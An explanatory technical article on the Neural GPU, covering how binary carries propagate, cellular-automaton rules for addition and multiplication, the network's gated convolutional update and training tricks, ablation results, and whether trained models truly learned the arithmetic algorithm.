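# Neural GPUs and the carry rules they learn for binary addition and multiplication

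## How binary numbers carry, and how a row of identical cells can add them

The Neural GPU is a neural network built as a grid of identical cells, each of which repeatedly updates its values based on its own current values and those of its neighbours. Kaiser and Sutskever introduced it at Google Brain in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015) and trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 digits. Their best models then made no errors in tests on 2,000-digit numbers, which suggested that a network could learn a general procedure for arithmetic from short examples alone. A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever reported that most trained models failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. Since then, researchers have disputed what such networks learn about carrying, and work in 2026 on newer networks of the same family, which also add and multiply, has renewed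 the dispute.

The dispute is hard to follow without understanding what a carry does and how a row of cells can add when each cell has access to only part of the number.

### What happens to a carry at each position

Binary numbers have only two digits, 0 and 1, called bits. The places are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on from the right, so 0111 is 4 + 2 + 1, or 7. Addition works as it does at school, starting with the rightmost column. When a column's total has more than one digit, the last digit stays in that column and the rest carries to the next column on the left. One plus one is 2, or 10 in binary, so the column gets a 0 and a 1 carries. If a carry has also come in from the right, the total is 3, or 11 in binary, so the column gets a 1 and a 1 carries.

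Number the positions from the right, starting at 0. Let x(i) and y(i) be the two bits at position i, c(i) the carry that comes into that position from below, and s(i) the digit of the sum. Nothing comes into the lowest position, so c(0) is 0. Circuit designers have names for what a position can do to a carry, and Harris (2004), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, a set of lecture slides on chip design, defines them by what comes out:

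- Two 1s **generate**: the outgoing carry is 1, whatever came in.
- A 1 and a 0, in either order, **propagate**: the outgoing carry equals the incoming one.
- Two 0s **kill**: the outgoing carry is 0, whatever came in.

Two formulas express all of this. They use OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two bits written side by side give 1 only if both are 1.

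c(i+1) = x(i)y(i) OR (x(i) XOR y(i))c(i)

s(i) = x(i) XOR y(i) XOR c(i)

The term x(i)y(i) in the carry formula is the generate case. The other term is the propagate case, where the incoming carry determines the outgoing one. Reineke derives both formulas from a table of the eight possible inputs in *Arithmetic Circuits*, course slides from Saarland University, and the reader can check them against the same table.

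Only a propagating position's outgoing carry depends on the carry coming in from the position below. The other two kinds determine their outgoing carry from their own bits. So a carry starts at a generating position, passes through any propagating positions directly above it, and stops at the first position that does not propagate. That run is a carry chain, and its length k is the number of propagating positions the carry passes through. In 0111 + 0001, position 0 generates, positions 1 and 2 propagate, and position 3 kills. The chain has length 2, and the carry becomes the top digit of the answer, 1000.

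### A rule for a row of cells

A cellular automaton is a regular arrangement of cells, each in one of a finite number of states. At each step, all cells update simultaneously using the same rule, which depends only on the states of neighbouring cells (Kari, *Cellular Automata*, 2013). John Conway's Game of Life is a familiar example.

To make a row of such cells add, give each position one cell and start that cell with the sum of its own two bits, which is 0, 1 or 2. (Those three starting values are kill, propagate and generate under other names.) Let v(i) be the value in cell i. At every step each cell works out

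new v(i) = (v(i) mod 2) + (v(i−1) div 2)

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2 and "div 2" means half, rounded down. Put plainly, a cell that holds 2 drops its 2, and the cell above it gains 1. Each cell reads itself and its lower neighbour and nothing else. Cell 0 has no lower neighbour and never gains anything.

For 0111 + 0001 the run goes like this:

| | Position 3 | Position 2 | Position 1 | Position 0 |
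|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Step 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2 is the carry moving left. After step 3 no cell holds a 2, so further steps change nothing. The row is then 1000, which is binary for 8.

A 2 at one position is worth the same as a 1 at the next higher position, so each step preserves the row's total, provided there is a spare cell at the top to hold the last carry. Once every cell holds 0 or 1, the row is the binary form of that total, so the rule cannot give a wrong answer.

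In 0101 + 1010, or 5 + 10, every column adds up to 1, so the row starts as 1111, which is already the answer, and the automaton takes no steps. All four positions propagate, but none generates a carry to pass on. The sum 0011 + 0011 takes one step. The row starts as 0022, both carries move at the same time, and the row becomes 0110, because neither carry has to cross a propagating position. The number of steps is the length of the longest carry chain plus one, or zero if no position generates. The number of carries and the length of the numbers affect the number of steps only through the length of that chain.

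The rule is a compressed version of one in *Binary addition and multiplication in cellular space*, which Katona submitted in 1981. Each of Katona's cells stores a sum bit and a carry bit, so it has four possible states. At each step, every cell adds its sum bit to its lower neighbour's carry. Once the cells hold the column sums, n cells need at most n − 1 more steps, which matches the three steps in the four-digit example.

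The same timing shows up in rules that nobody wrote by hand. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained neural cellular automata, in which a small neural network takes the place of the fixed rule, to add numbers of 4 and 8 bits. They recorded the step after which each output bit stayed correct. Bits that no carry reached settled after 6 to 9 steps, and bits at the end of the longest chains after 33 to 35. Across three models each extra position in the chain cost about 3.5 steps on average, with a range from 2.6 to 4.4. The cost is higher than one step because each bit in their grid fills a disc with a radius of 4 cells, and the carry has to get from one disc to the next. (They count the generating position as part of the chain, so their chain of 8 has length 7 here.)

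### Local steps, distant effects

The steps above are local, since no cell reads beyond its neighbour, but the answer is not, because a digit of the sum can depend on distant input bits. Harris gives the example of 1111 + 0000. The sum is 1111 with no carry into the lowest position, but a carry in makes it 0000 with a carry out at the top, so changing one bit at the bottom changes every digit of the result. More generally, Reineke notes that the top output bit of an n-bit adder depends on all 2n + 1 inputs, which are the n bits of each number and the carry into the lowest position.

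Unlike binary addition, multiplying by 3 in base 6 is local in both respects, according to the notes at Wolfram Science. Tripling a base-6 digit leaves 0 or 3 in its place and carries at most 2, so the total never exceeds 5 and no carry can cause another. Each output digit therefore depends on only two input digits, and a cellular automaton can compute the whole answer in one step. In binary addition, a propagating position can always pass a carry further.

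Even if each step lets a cell affect only its neighbours, enough steps let it affect distant cells correctly. A rule's reach is the distance over which an input can influence a cell after a given number of steps, and here it grows by one cell per step. Adding two 2,000-digit numbers could therefore need up to 2,000 steps, enough for a carry from the lowest position to reach the spare cell at the top. Any rule that stopped earlier would get some sums wrong. A rule that took into account only the 20 positions below each digit could go wrong only on sums with carry chains longer than that, which are rare among random numbers.

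A row of cells adds slowly because it has no long wires and must pass the carry from neighbour to neighbour, but addition itself can be faster. *Parallel Prefix Computation* (Ladner and Fischer, 1980) uses the fact that a run of positions can generate or propagate a carry just as a single position can. When two adjacent runs are joined, the joined run generates a carry if its upper half generates one, or if the upper half propagates and the lower half generates. It propagates only if both halves do. A circuit with long wires can therefore join positions into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on, computing every carry in a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of n. For 64-bit numbers, Ladner and Fischer's design is 14 logic gates deep, while a ripple-carry adder, which passes the carry from position to position, is 129 gates deep by Reineke's formula.

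Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues from the local steps that long-range dependency comes from how researchers lay out the digits and the kind of network they use, not from multiplication itself. Researchers often blame long carry chains instead when neural networks fail at multiplication. On Wei's account, a signal that moves cell by cell is not a long-range dependency, just as sunlight that takes eight minutes to arrive is not action at a distance. That seems right as a description of the steps. But the lowest bit in Harris's example changes every digit of the sum on any layout, so the distant effect is a property of addition. A good layout shortens the path between the values that have to meet and can make each step simpler, but the carry still has to travel along that path.

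### Numbers one above the other, and numbers end to end

The description so far assumes that x(i) and y(i) are in the same cell. Aligning the operands this way makes addition about as simple as a computation on long inputs can be. A machine that reads one column at a time, from the lowest up, needs only two states, "carry is 0" and "carry is 1", for numbers of any length. If the carry is 0 and the column holds two 1s, the machine writes 0 and switches to "carry is 1". If the carry is 1 and the column holds two 0s, it writes 1 and switches back. Every other column leaves the state unchanged.

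Kaiser and Sutskever illustrate the aligned case with 9 + 5, writing 1001 above 1010, lowest digit first, with the sum 0111 underneath. Each column can be read as a triple of two inputs and an output, and the correct sequences of triples form a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. Methods for learning such machines from examples have existed since the 1980s, so Kaiser and Sutskever chose the harder format, with the first number, a plus sign and the second number in a single row.

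In that row, the lowest digits of two d-digit numbers are d + 1 cells apart, so for 2,000-digit numbers the distance is 2,001 cells. A machine that reads the row from one end would have to store the entire first number before it reached the second, and no fixed number of states is enough to do that for numbers of any length. A row of cells can add the numbers, but it must first bring the matching digits together across that distance.

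One local way to do this is a queue. Every cell has an extra slot, and the second number's digits start in the slots of their own cells. A digit moves one cell toward the start of the row whenever the next slot is empty. The lowest digit moves first, and each higher digit starts one step after the one before it. They collect in order at the start of the row, each lined up with the matching digit of the first number. The last digit arrives after 2d steps. The carries can follow closely behind the digits, since the lowest columns are complete before the highest ones. A network trained on concatenated operands must find some equivalent way to move the digits as well as a carry rule, and a wrong sum alone is not enough to tell which of the two failed.

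### Why multiplication is harder, and why cells can still do it

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. In binary these partial products are easy to compute, since x(i)y(j) is 1 only if both bits are 1, and each belongs at position i + j. Adding them is harder. The middle column for two n-digit numbers contains n partial products, so column sums are no longer limited to 2. For 111 × 111, which is 7 × 7, the column sums from the highest position down are 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1.

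The rule from the adding row works here unchanged. The row becomes 0 2 1 2 0 1 after one step, then 1 0 2 0 0 1, then 1 1 0 0 0 1, which is 49. With longer numbers, a column can hold 4 or more and pass on a carry of 2 or more. A cell with a fixed number of states cannot store a sum that grows with n. The digits also don't start where they are needed, because every bit of one number must be multiplied by every bit of the other. Kaiser and Sutskever note that multiplication, unlike addition, has no regular form even when the operands are aligned.

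Both difficulties go away if the partial products arrive a few at a time. Wei gives the rule for a grid of 2n by n cells in which the cell at row i and column j starts with x(i)y(j). At each step, every partial product moves diagonally to the row with the next higher place value and one column closer to column 0, so it reaches row i + j of column 0 after j steps. The cells in column 0 apply the same remainder-and-carry rule as before and add any product that has just arrived. At most one product arrives per cell at each step, so no value exceeds 3, and the number of steps grows in proportion to n. This count doesn't include computing the n² partial products, which are already in the grid when the automaton starts.

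Katona's multiplier starts from the bare digits of the two numbers. The numbers, with zeros between their digits, slide past each other along one row of cells. Wherever two digits meet, a second row underneath adds their product to its running total. The last product appears after 2n − 1 steps, and the remaining carries are finished after 3n steps. However, the two rows follow different rules, so the cells are identical only within a row.

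Atrubin's algorithm lets a cellular automaton multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n. Goyal (1976), in *A Note on Atrubin's Real-Time Iterative Multiplier*, gave a version for a one-dimensional array in which all the cells, including the first, are identical. The speed comes from cells working in parallel. About n cells running for about n steps still perform about n² small operations, as in pencil-and-paper multiplication. Kaiser and Sutskever cited Atrubin's algorithm as a reason to expect that a network built like a cellular automaton could multiply. The algorithm shows that a suitable rule exists for discrete cells, but not that training on examples will find one.

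## The Neural GPU: structure and training

The cells in Kaiser and Sutskever's network update simultaneously from their neighbours' values, like the cells of an adding automaton, but their update rule is learned instead of written by hand. About 30,000 adjustable parameters determine the rule. Training has to find parameter values that turn a row of input symbols into the right answer, using only example problems and their answers.

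### The input and the grid

The input is a row of symbols, with each number written lowest bit first. The symbols are 0, 1, the operator sign and a blank for padding. Zeros fill the high places of the shorter number so that both have d bits. With the sign between them, the two numbers take up n = 2d + 1 positions. For 5 + 14 with d = 4, the input is 1010+0111 and the correct output is 11001 (1 + 2 + 16 = 19), followed by four blanks. A product of two d-bit numbers has at most 2d bits, so it fits in the same row.

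The choice of layout affects how often training succeeds. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, used small networks to compare this layout with one that leaves out the padding zeros and one that places the numbers digit under digit. Addition succeeded most often with aligned numbers and least often without padding, which fits the idea that bringing matching digits together is part of the difficulty. However, aligning the numbers made multiplication harder to learn. No alignment can bring together all the pairs of bits that multiplication needs, which would explain why aligning the numbers doesn't help, but not why it makes learning harder.

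The grid itself is a strip, n cells long and w cells wide. Each cell holds m numbers, so the state is a block of numbers of shape [w, n, m]. Kaiser and Sutskever call the state the "mental image" and each of the m numbers at a cell a map, while Price and colleagues call the maps filters. To fill the grid, the network uses an embedding, a table with m learned numbers for each symbol. It looks up the symbol at position k and writes its m numbers into cell k of the first column, the line of cells that runs the length of the strip along one edge. In symbols, with E for the table and i(k) for the symbol:

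s₀[0, k, :] = E[i(k)]

Every other number in the grid starts at 0. The standard width is 4, so three quarters of the cells begin empty and can serve as working space. Two 20-bit numbers require a grid of 41 × 4 cells, and two 2,000-bit numbers require one of 4,001 × 4. Both grids use the same parameters because all cells share them.

### How a cell updates

Each update is a convolutional gated recurrent unit, or CGRU. It adapts the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014 for networks that receive a new input at every step. A Neural GPU receives nothing after the start, because the whole problem is already in the grid. If s is the current state, the CGRU computes

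u = σ(U′ ∗ s + B′)

r = σ(U″ ∗ s + B″)

CGRU(s) = u ⊙ s + (1 − u) ⊙ tanh(U ∗ (r ⊙ s) + B)

Here ⊙ multiplies two blocks of numbers entry by entry. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The U's and B's are parameters. The sign ∗ stands for convolution, the only operation in the formulas that combines values from different cells. For map i of the cell in column x at position y, it gives

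(U ∗ s)[x, y, i] = the sum over a, b and c of s[x+a, y+b, c] · U[a, b, c, i]

where a and b each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and c runs over all the maps. With 24 maps, that is a weighted sum of 9 × 24 = 216 numbers, taken from the 3 × 3 block of cells around the one in question. Positions outside the grid count as 0. The weights depend on where a neighbour lies relative to the cell, but not on where the cell lies in the grid.

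The tanh term is the candidate, a possible new value for each number in the state. The actual new value is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, and the update gate u is the weight on the old value. If a number is 0.8, its candidate is −0.6 and u is 0.9, the new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.66. When u is 1 the old value stays, and when u is 0 the candidate replaces it. Each of the m numbers in each cell has its own gate value, so a cell can keep some of its numbers and overwrite the rest.

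The reset gate r acts earlier, on the values that go into the candidate. Where r is 0, the corresponding state value contributes nothing to the candidates of its own cell or the neighbouring cells, although it still affects the gates. A neighbour's reset gate depends on that neighbour's own neighbours, so a single CGRU can let a cell be influenced by cells two positions away.

Simple weights are enough to move data. Suppose that one map has an update gate of 0 and a reset gate of 1 everywhere, and that its candidate's only non-zero weight is on the same map in the next cell along the strip. Each update then shifts that map's whole pattern by one cell, although tanh compresses the values. Trained networks do something similar. In a video of a network trained to output its input twice, Kaiser and Sutskever saw part of the embedded input moving along the strip at every step. Addition from a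 single row also needs this kind of movement.

### From the first step to the answer

Each step of the standard model applies two CGRUs in turn, each with its own parameters. The network takes n steps, where n is the number of symbols in the input, so it performs 82 CGRU updates for two 20-bit numbers and 8,002 for two 2,000-bit numbers. Longer problems therefore get more steps without any change to the network. The total work grows with n², as it does for Atrubin's multiplier. Price and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a network whose work grew only in proportion to n could not do long multiplication by any known method.

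After the last step, the network reads its answer from the first column alone. It multiplies the m numbers in each cell of that column by an output matrix to get a score for each of the four symbols, then outputs the symbol with the highest score at that position. Training converts the scores to probabilities and reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct symbol.

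The loss depends only on the final state, so any sequence of states that ends in the right symbols counts as equally good. No training example shows where a carry should be at step 10, or that there should be carries at all. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) instead train their networks on a record of every symbol that an expert program reads and writes and every move it makes. They cite E. M. Gold's 1967 theorem that no method can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone. The theorem is about the whole class of computable functions, so it does not rule out learning addition from inputs and outputs. However, it removes any general guarantee that a network with correct outputs has found the intended procedure.

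Training adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, which traces the error in the answer back through every update to find how each parameter contributed. Over 82 updates, this signal can shrink to almost nothing, a problem known as vanishing gradients. An update gate near 1 passes the signal back almost unchanged, just as it passes the value forward, so Kaiser and Sutskever regard the gates as crucial.

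The standard settings are a width of w = 4, m = 24 maps and 3 × 3 kernels, the blocks of weights used in the convolutions. A kernel bank, the full set of weights in one convolution, has 3 × 3 × 24 × 24 = 5,184 parameters. Each step has two CGRUs with three banks each, which gives 31,104 parameters. The biases B, the embedding and the output matrix add only a few hundred, so the total agrees with the published figure of about 30,000.

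A width of 4 is convenient but not necessary, because a strip one cell wide with four times as many maps can represent every function that the wider one can. Kaiser and Sutskever also trained a successful multiplier with w = 1 and m = 64. Widening the strip gives the network more room for intermediate values without adding parameters, whereas adding maps increases the parameter count roughly in proportion to m².

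### How far it is a cellular automaton

*TextNCA* (2026), which applies neural cellular automata to language, lists shared parameters, local access and repetition of one rule as the properties these systems depend on. The Neural GPU has all three, except that it alternates two rules within each step.

Price and colleagues write that "The Neural GPU is a cellular automaton". Kaiser and Sutskever had more carefully called the two quite similar, except that cellular automata are discrete and have no gates, which they considered large exceptions. Gating now looks like the smaller difference, because a gate is part of the local rule and *TextNCA* itself uses a GRU update gate to control how much each cell changes.

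The continuous values matter more. In the hand-written adding rule, states are discrete, so a carry represented by a 2 is still exactly 2 after crossing 500 cells. If a Neural GPU represents a carry by a value near 0.9 in some map, that value may change slightly at every cell it crosses. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) compares this to copying a videotape, which loses quality each time, unlike copying a DVD, where small errors are rounded back to 0 or 1. Wei considers a system with local interactions and a shared rule a cellular automaton only if its states are also discrete.

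Continuous cells can behave almost discretely if the weights are right. If an update replaces x by tanh(3x), a value of 0.8 becomes 0.98 and then 0.99, and stays there, so small errors shrink instead of growing. The CGRU equations don't require such weights, so training has to find them. Freivalds and Liepins (2017) later built more of this behaviour into the network with hard nonlinearities, which go flat at fixed limits, and also added gates that shift data diagonally. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, they report that the changes shortened training and improved generalization.

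The adding automaton reaches a row that no longer changes, so extra steps don't change the result. But a Neural GPU must have the right symbols in its first column after exactly n steps, and it is not trained to reach a state that would stay correct if the run continued.

### Training on numbers of up to 20 bits

Kaiser and Sutskever used 10,000 random examples for each length from 1 to 20 bits, about 200,000 in all. There are only 4,096 pairs of 6-bit numbers, so the training set can contain nearly all of the shortest problems, but it contains only about one in a hundred million of the roughly 10¹² pairs of 20-bit numbers. Some addition models trained on just 100 examples per length still worked at 200 bits, though multiplication never succeeded with so few.

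Training on these examples in the plain way rarely gives a good model, and Kaiser and Sutskever added several techniques to it.

Training follows a curriculum that starts with short numbers and moves to longer ones, for example from 6 bits to 7, only when the share of fully correct answers at the current length passes a threshold such as 90%. Two 1-bit numbers need only six CGRU updates, so the error is propagated back through few steps, and a rule that works on short numbers gives training a starting point for the next length. One batch in five instead uses a length drawn at random from 1 to 20, so that training includes some long problems from the start.

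**Parameter sharing relaxation.** A rule that must be the same at every step is hard to find, because a change that helps at one step may hurt at another. Kaiser and Sutskever therefore start with several sets of parameters, often six, and cycle through them, using one set per step. The loss includes a penalty for each parameter's distance from its average over the sets, multiplied by a factor called the relaxation pull. The pull starts small and grows each time the curriculum advances, which draws the sets together. Once the curriculum reaches 20 bits, they replace the sets with their average and continue training with that single set.

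They call this technique crucial for multiplication. Almost all of their 729 runs with it fitted the training data. Networks with 24 maps trained without it had trouble fitting even the training examples, and the few that managed it failed on longer numbers.

**Dropout on the whole state.** Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. Earlier work had found it harmful when applied to the values that a recurrent network passes from step to step, but all the values in a Neural GPU's state are of this kind. Kaiser and Sutskever applied dropout to the entire state at every step, at a low rate of 6%, 9% or 13.5%. At 9%, a number that stays in one place for 41 steps has only a 2% chance of never being set to zero, so a network that kept a digit in only one number would lose it in almost every run. Kaiser and Sutskever presume that dropout leads the network to store information redundantly.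 They found it necessary for multipliers that work at 2,000 bits.

**Gradient noise.** To make training faster and more stable, Kaiser and Sutskever add random noise to the gradient, the list of corrections to the parameters, at each step. The variance of the noise falls with the square root of the number of steps taken. They also multiply the noise by the share of answers that are not fully correct, so a perfect model receives none. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues, including Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) suggests that noise helps training escape from poor solutions that no small correction can improve.

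**Gate cutoff.** An ordinary sigmoid comes close to 0 and 1 but never reaches them. The Neural GPU stretches it slightly and cuts off the ends:

σ′(x) = max(0, min(1, 1.2σ(x) − 0.1))

With the cutoff, the gate is exactly 1 for inputs above about 2.4 and exactly 0 below about −2.4. This matters most over long runs. With an update gate of 0.999, about 92% of an old value remains after the 82 updates of a 20-bit problem, but only 0.03% remains after the 8,002 updates of a 2,000-bit one. With a gate of exactly 1, the value does not change. Kaiser and Sutskever report only that the cutoff "helps slightly".

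To find good settings, Kaiser and Sutskever tried three values each for the learning rate, the scale of the initial parameters, the growth of the relaxation pull, the curriculum threshold, the noise and the dropout rate. Trying every combination took 3⁶ = 729 runs per task, each with a different seed, or random starting point. Their published results come from the best runs, and usually only a few of the 729 worked at 2,000 bits.

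### Which techniques made a difference

A search for the best of 729 models gives little information about what any one technique contributes. Price and colleagues measured this with an ablation, changing one part of the model at a time and retraining it. They trained each version with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks, then measured the share of runs that ended with under 1% error, both on the training data and on test problems much longer than any in training. An answer with a single wrong digit counted as an error. The usual command in the code's instructions (Kaiser and Price, in *neural-gpu*) sets a maximum length of 201 symbols, which fits two 100-digit numbers and a sign.

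| Version | Fits training data, 24 maps | Fits training data, 128 maps | Passes longer tests, 24 maps | Passes longer tests, 128 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 70% | 99% | 41% | 53% |
| Without tanh cutoff | 58% | 99% | 29% | 45% |
| Without dropout | 83% | 100% | 35% | 46% |
| One set of weights from the start | 67% | 77% | 44% | 62% |
| With gradient noise | 72% | 100% | 43% | 53% |
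| With batch normalization | 85% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| Residual network instead of GRU | 20% | 91% | 16% | 18% |

Each figure is based on about 195 runs. If the runs are independent, the difference between two figures in the test columns has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a difference of less than 10 points could easily be due to chance.

The clearest result came from replacing the gates with residual connections, which add each new value to the old one instead of mixing the two. The share of successful runs fell to 16% and 18%, which agrees with Kaiser and Sutskever's view that gating is essential. Batch normalization, which rescales values to a common average and spread, made the training data easier to fit at 24 maps but roughly halved success on longer problems at both sizes. A good fit at 20 bits therefore does not reliably predict how a network performs at 100 bits.

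Removing the tanh cutoff lowered results by 12 points with 24 maps and by 8 with 128, a larger effect than "helps slightly" suggests. But the two papers may describe different cutoffs. The 2015 paper applies one to the sigmoid in the gates, while Price and colleagues apply one to the tanh in the candidate, hoping to make the values "more 'digital'".

Dropout made the training data harder to fit but improved results on longer problems slightly, by 6 or 7 points, as one would expect if it forces the network to store information redundantly. Relaxation made results on longer problems worse by a similar amount. Runs that used one set of weights from the start did better by 3 points at 24 maps and 9 at 128. The table's evidence against relaxation is therefore nearly as strong as its evidence for dropout.

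The training columns suggest a reason. At 128 maps, relaxation raised the share of runs that fitted the training data from 77% to 99%, so it made training easier, as Kaiser and Sutskever said. But if every run that passed the longer tests also fitted its training data, about four in five of the fitted runs generalized without relaxation and only about half did with it. Perhaps some of the additional runs fitted the short examples with rules that depended on having different weights at different steps, and averaging the weights did not fully undo this. We cannot test that explanation from the table. Nor can we tell whether relaxation is crucial for multiplication, because one task in 13 can move the average by at most 8 percentage points.

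Gradient noise made no measurable difference, with 43% against 41% at 24 maps and 53% in both cases at 128. Price and colleagues also point out that the released code had the noise switched off by default, although the 2015 paper presents it as important.

Neelakantan and colleagues had found a benefit from noise on binary multiplication alone. In 7,290 runs, they trained models on 20-digit numbers and tested them on 200-digit ones. With noise, 58 models had under 1% error, compared with 28 without it. For under 5% error, the counts were 570 and 387. These results are compatible with those of Price and colleagues. Even with noise, fewer than 2% of runs had under 1% error, and doubling such a low rate on one task would not show up in an average over 195 runs on 13 tasks. Noise seems to help when the aim is to find a rare good multiplier among thousands of attempts, whereas Price and colleagues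 were measuring how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

The number of maps mattered about as much as any of the techniques. Increasing it from 24 to 128 raised the standard model's success rate on longer problems from 41% to 53%. With 256 maps the rate stayed at 53%, although every run then fitted its training data. Larger networks continued to help on harder tasks, especially with a better curriculum. Kaiser and Sutskever had failed to train a network for long decimal multiplication, but Price and colleagues succeeded with 128, 256 and 512 maps by training first in base 2, then in base 4 and finally in base 10. Training in base 10 from the start failed with 128 and 256 maps and gave unreliable results with 512.

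## The view that the network learned the algorithm

Kaiser and Sutskever state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. They reason that an algorithm, such as school addition, works on inputs of any size. There is no particular reason to expect a network that has only picked up regularities in its training examples to keep working on longer ones. They therefore tested their networks on numbers a hundred times as long as any in training, and they report "no single error" on any input they tried. They stopped at about 2,000 bits because of technical limits in their implementation, so their tests found no length at which the best networks began to fail.

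### Results against two other networks

A test case counted as correct only if every bit of the answer was right, which is a strict standard for long numbers. A network that got each bit right 9,999 times out of 10,000, with independent mistakes, would still make an error in about one in three of the 4,000-bit products of 2,000-bit numbers.

Kaiser and Sutskever compared the Neural GPU with two other networks. One was an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with attention. It reads the input symbol by symbol into a memory of fixed size, and attention lets it look back at any part of the input while writing the answer. It had about 200,000 parameters, compared with the Neural GPU's 30,000. The other was the stack-RNN, which Joulin and Mikolov (2015) had introduced a few months earlier in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*. It is a recurrent network with added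 stacks, which are memories that can grow as needed but give access only to their top.

| Task and length | Neural GPU | Stack-RNN | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | no result | 0% |
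| Multiplication, 25 bits | 100% | no result | 0% |
| Multiplication, 200 bits | 100% | no result | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | no result | 0% |

All three networks added 20-bit numbers perfectly, so on addition they differed only beyond the training lengths. At 25 bits, the LSTM got more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

The other networks had a fair chance on addition. The LSTM got the same training techniques as the Neural GPU, including the curriculum and the gradient noise. For the stack-RNN, Kaiser and Sutskever ran the published code from 729 seeds and kept the best result. Joulin and Mikolov had trained on pairs of numbers totaling fewer than 20 bits and tested on pairs totaling up to 60, so the stack-RNN's 88% on two 100-bit numbers is well beyond anything they had reported. There is much less evidence for comparing the networks on multiplication. There is no stack-RNN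 result, and the LSTM could not fit the training data, so its scores of zero at greater lengths add no information.

### Why multiplication mattered

Doubling the length of two numbers doubles the work of adding them but quadruples the work of long multiplication. Multiplying two 20-bit numbers this way takes 400 partial products, while multiplying two 2,000-bit numbers takes 4 million. Faster methods exist, but Kaiser and Sutskever point out that no known algorithm multiplies numbers in time proportional to their length.

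The Neural GPU performs enough operations for this, since their number also grows with n². According to Price and colleagues, the number grows only in proportion to n for an ordinary recurrent network and for the Neural Turing Machine, a network that reads and writes a separate memory.

Enough computation doesn't guarantee the right answer, but multiplication also allows fewer shortcuts than addition. Most digits of a random sum depend only on the columns just below them, so a network could get most digits right with a rule that uses only a few nearby columns. The middle bits of a product depend on nearly every bit of both numbers. A network that gets them all right must have combined those bits somehow, even if it uses shortcuts for the carries.

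Kaiser and Sutskever claimed to have the first neural network that could learn an algorithm whose running time grows faster than its input. The closest competitor was the Grid LSTM, which arranges LSTM cells in a grid. By Price and colleagues' count, its work also grows with n². In *Grid Long Short-Term Memory*, Kalchbrenner, Danihelka and Graves (2015) report that their best network, which had 18 layers, learned to add two 15-digit decimal numbers from fewer than 550,000 examples. Kaiser and Sutskever mistakenly described the task as multiplication, which would have weakened their own claim. The Grid LSTM was trained and tested only on 15-digit numbers, so the result doesn't show whether it could add longer ones. A year later, Price and colleagues still knew of no other model that had learned to multiply integers much longer than those in its training.

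### Other tasks, a single row and 2,000 examples

The same architecture also learned to copy a sequence, reverse it, write it out twice, and sort its bits so that all the 0s come first, which requires counting the 0s. Kaiser and Sutskever trained it on sequences of up to 41 symbols and found no errors at any length they tried, up to 4,001. None of these tasks involves a carry, but they require cells to pass information over long distances. Reversing 4,001 symbols, for example, means moving the first one 4,000 cells. So at least some trained networks could move data reliably across thousands of cells.

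Success at multiplication did not depend on the grid's extra columns either, because the single-row multiplier with 64 maps also worked at 2,000 bits. Kaiser and Sutskever had thought that networks with fewer parameters might generalize more often, since they have less room for rules that fit only the training data. To their surprise, the number of maps made little difference, and the largest networks they tried, with 128 maps, produced the most models that generalized.

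The addition models that reached 200 bits after training on 100 examples per length are harder to explain without a general rule. Their training sets held about 2,000 sums, whose answers contain only 23,000 bits. A network with 30,000 parameters probably had room to memorize those answers instead of learning a rule.

More recent work supports the idea that training can favor general rules even when the examples don't require them. Papazov and colleagues constructed faulty controllers for binary addition and multiplication that match the expert program on every problem within the training lengths but stop too early on longer ones. Their larger networks had enough capacity to represent these faulty rules, yet five of the six configurations in each set of runs kept working up to the longest numbers tested (5,000 bits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication). Unlike a Neural GPU, which is trained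 only on answers, those networks were trained on every step of the expert's work.

### The best of 729 runs

Kaiser and Sutskever state that each 100% in the Neural GPU's column comes from the best model in a 729-run search. Many of the other models generalized to 40 or even 200 bits but not to 2,000. One success shows that a Neural GPU can learn to multiply long numbers, but the other runs suggest that training usually doesn't produce a network that can.

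The gradient-noise experiment by Neelakantan and colleagues, with ten times as many runs, gives a better idea of how such runs are distributed. Their counts for multiplication at four error levels show how many came close:

| Error at 200 digits | Runs without gradient noise | Runs with gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 28 | 58 |
| 1% to 2% | 62 | 101 |
| 2% to 3% | 82 | 123 |
| 3% to 5% | 215 | 288 |

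The counts rise steadily from the lowest error band, and near misses far outnumber successes. The runs therefore seem to have learned a range of better and worse approximations, with the published models at the more accurate end. If each run had either found the algorithm or missed it, we would expect a cluster of runs with no errors and then a gap. The evidence is not conclusive, because the lowest band does not separate runs with no errors from runs with 0.9%, and some of the 58 may have been exact.

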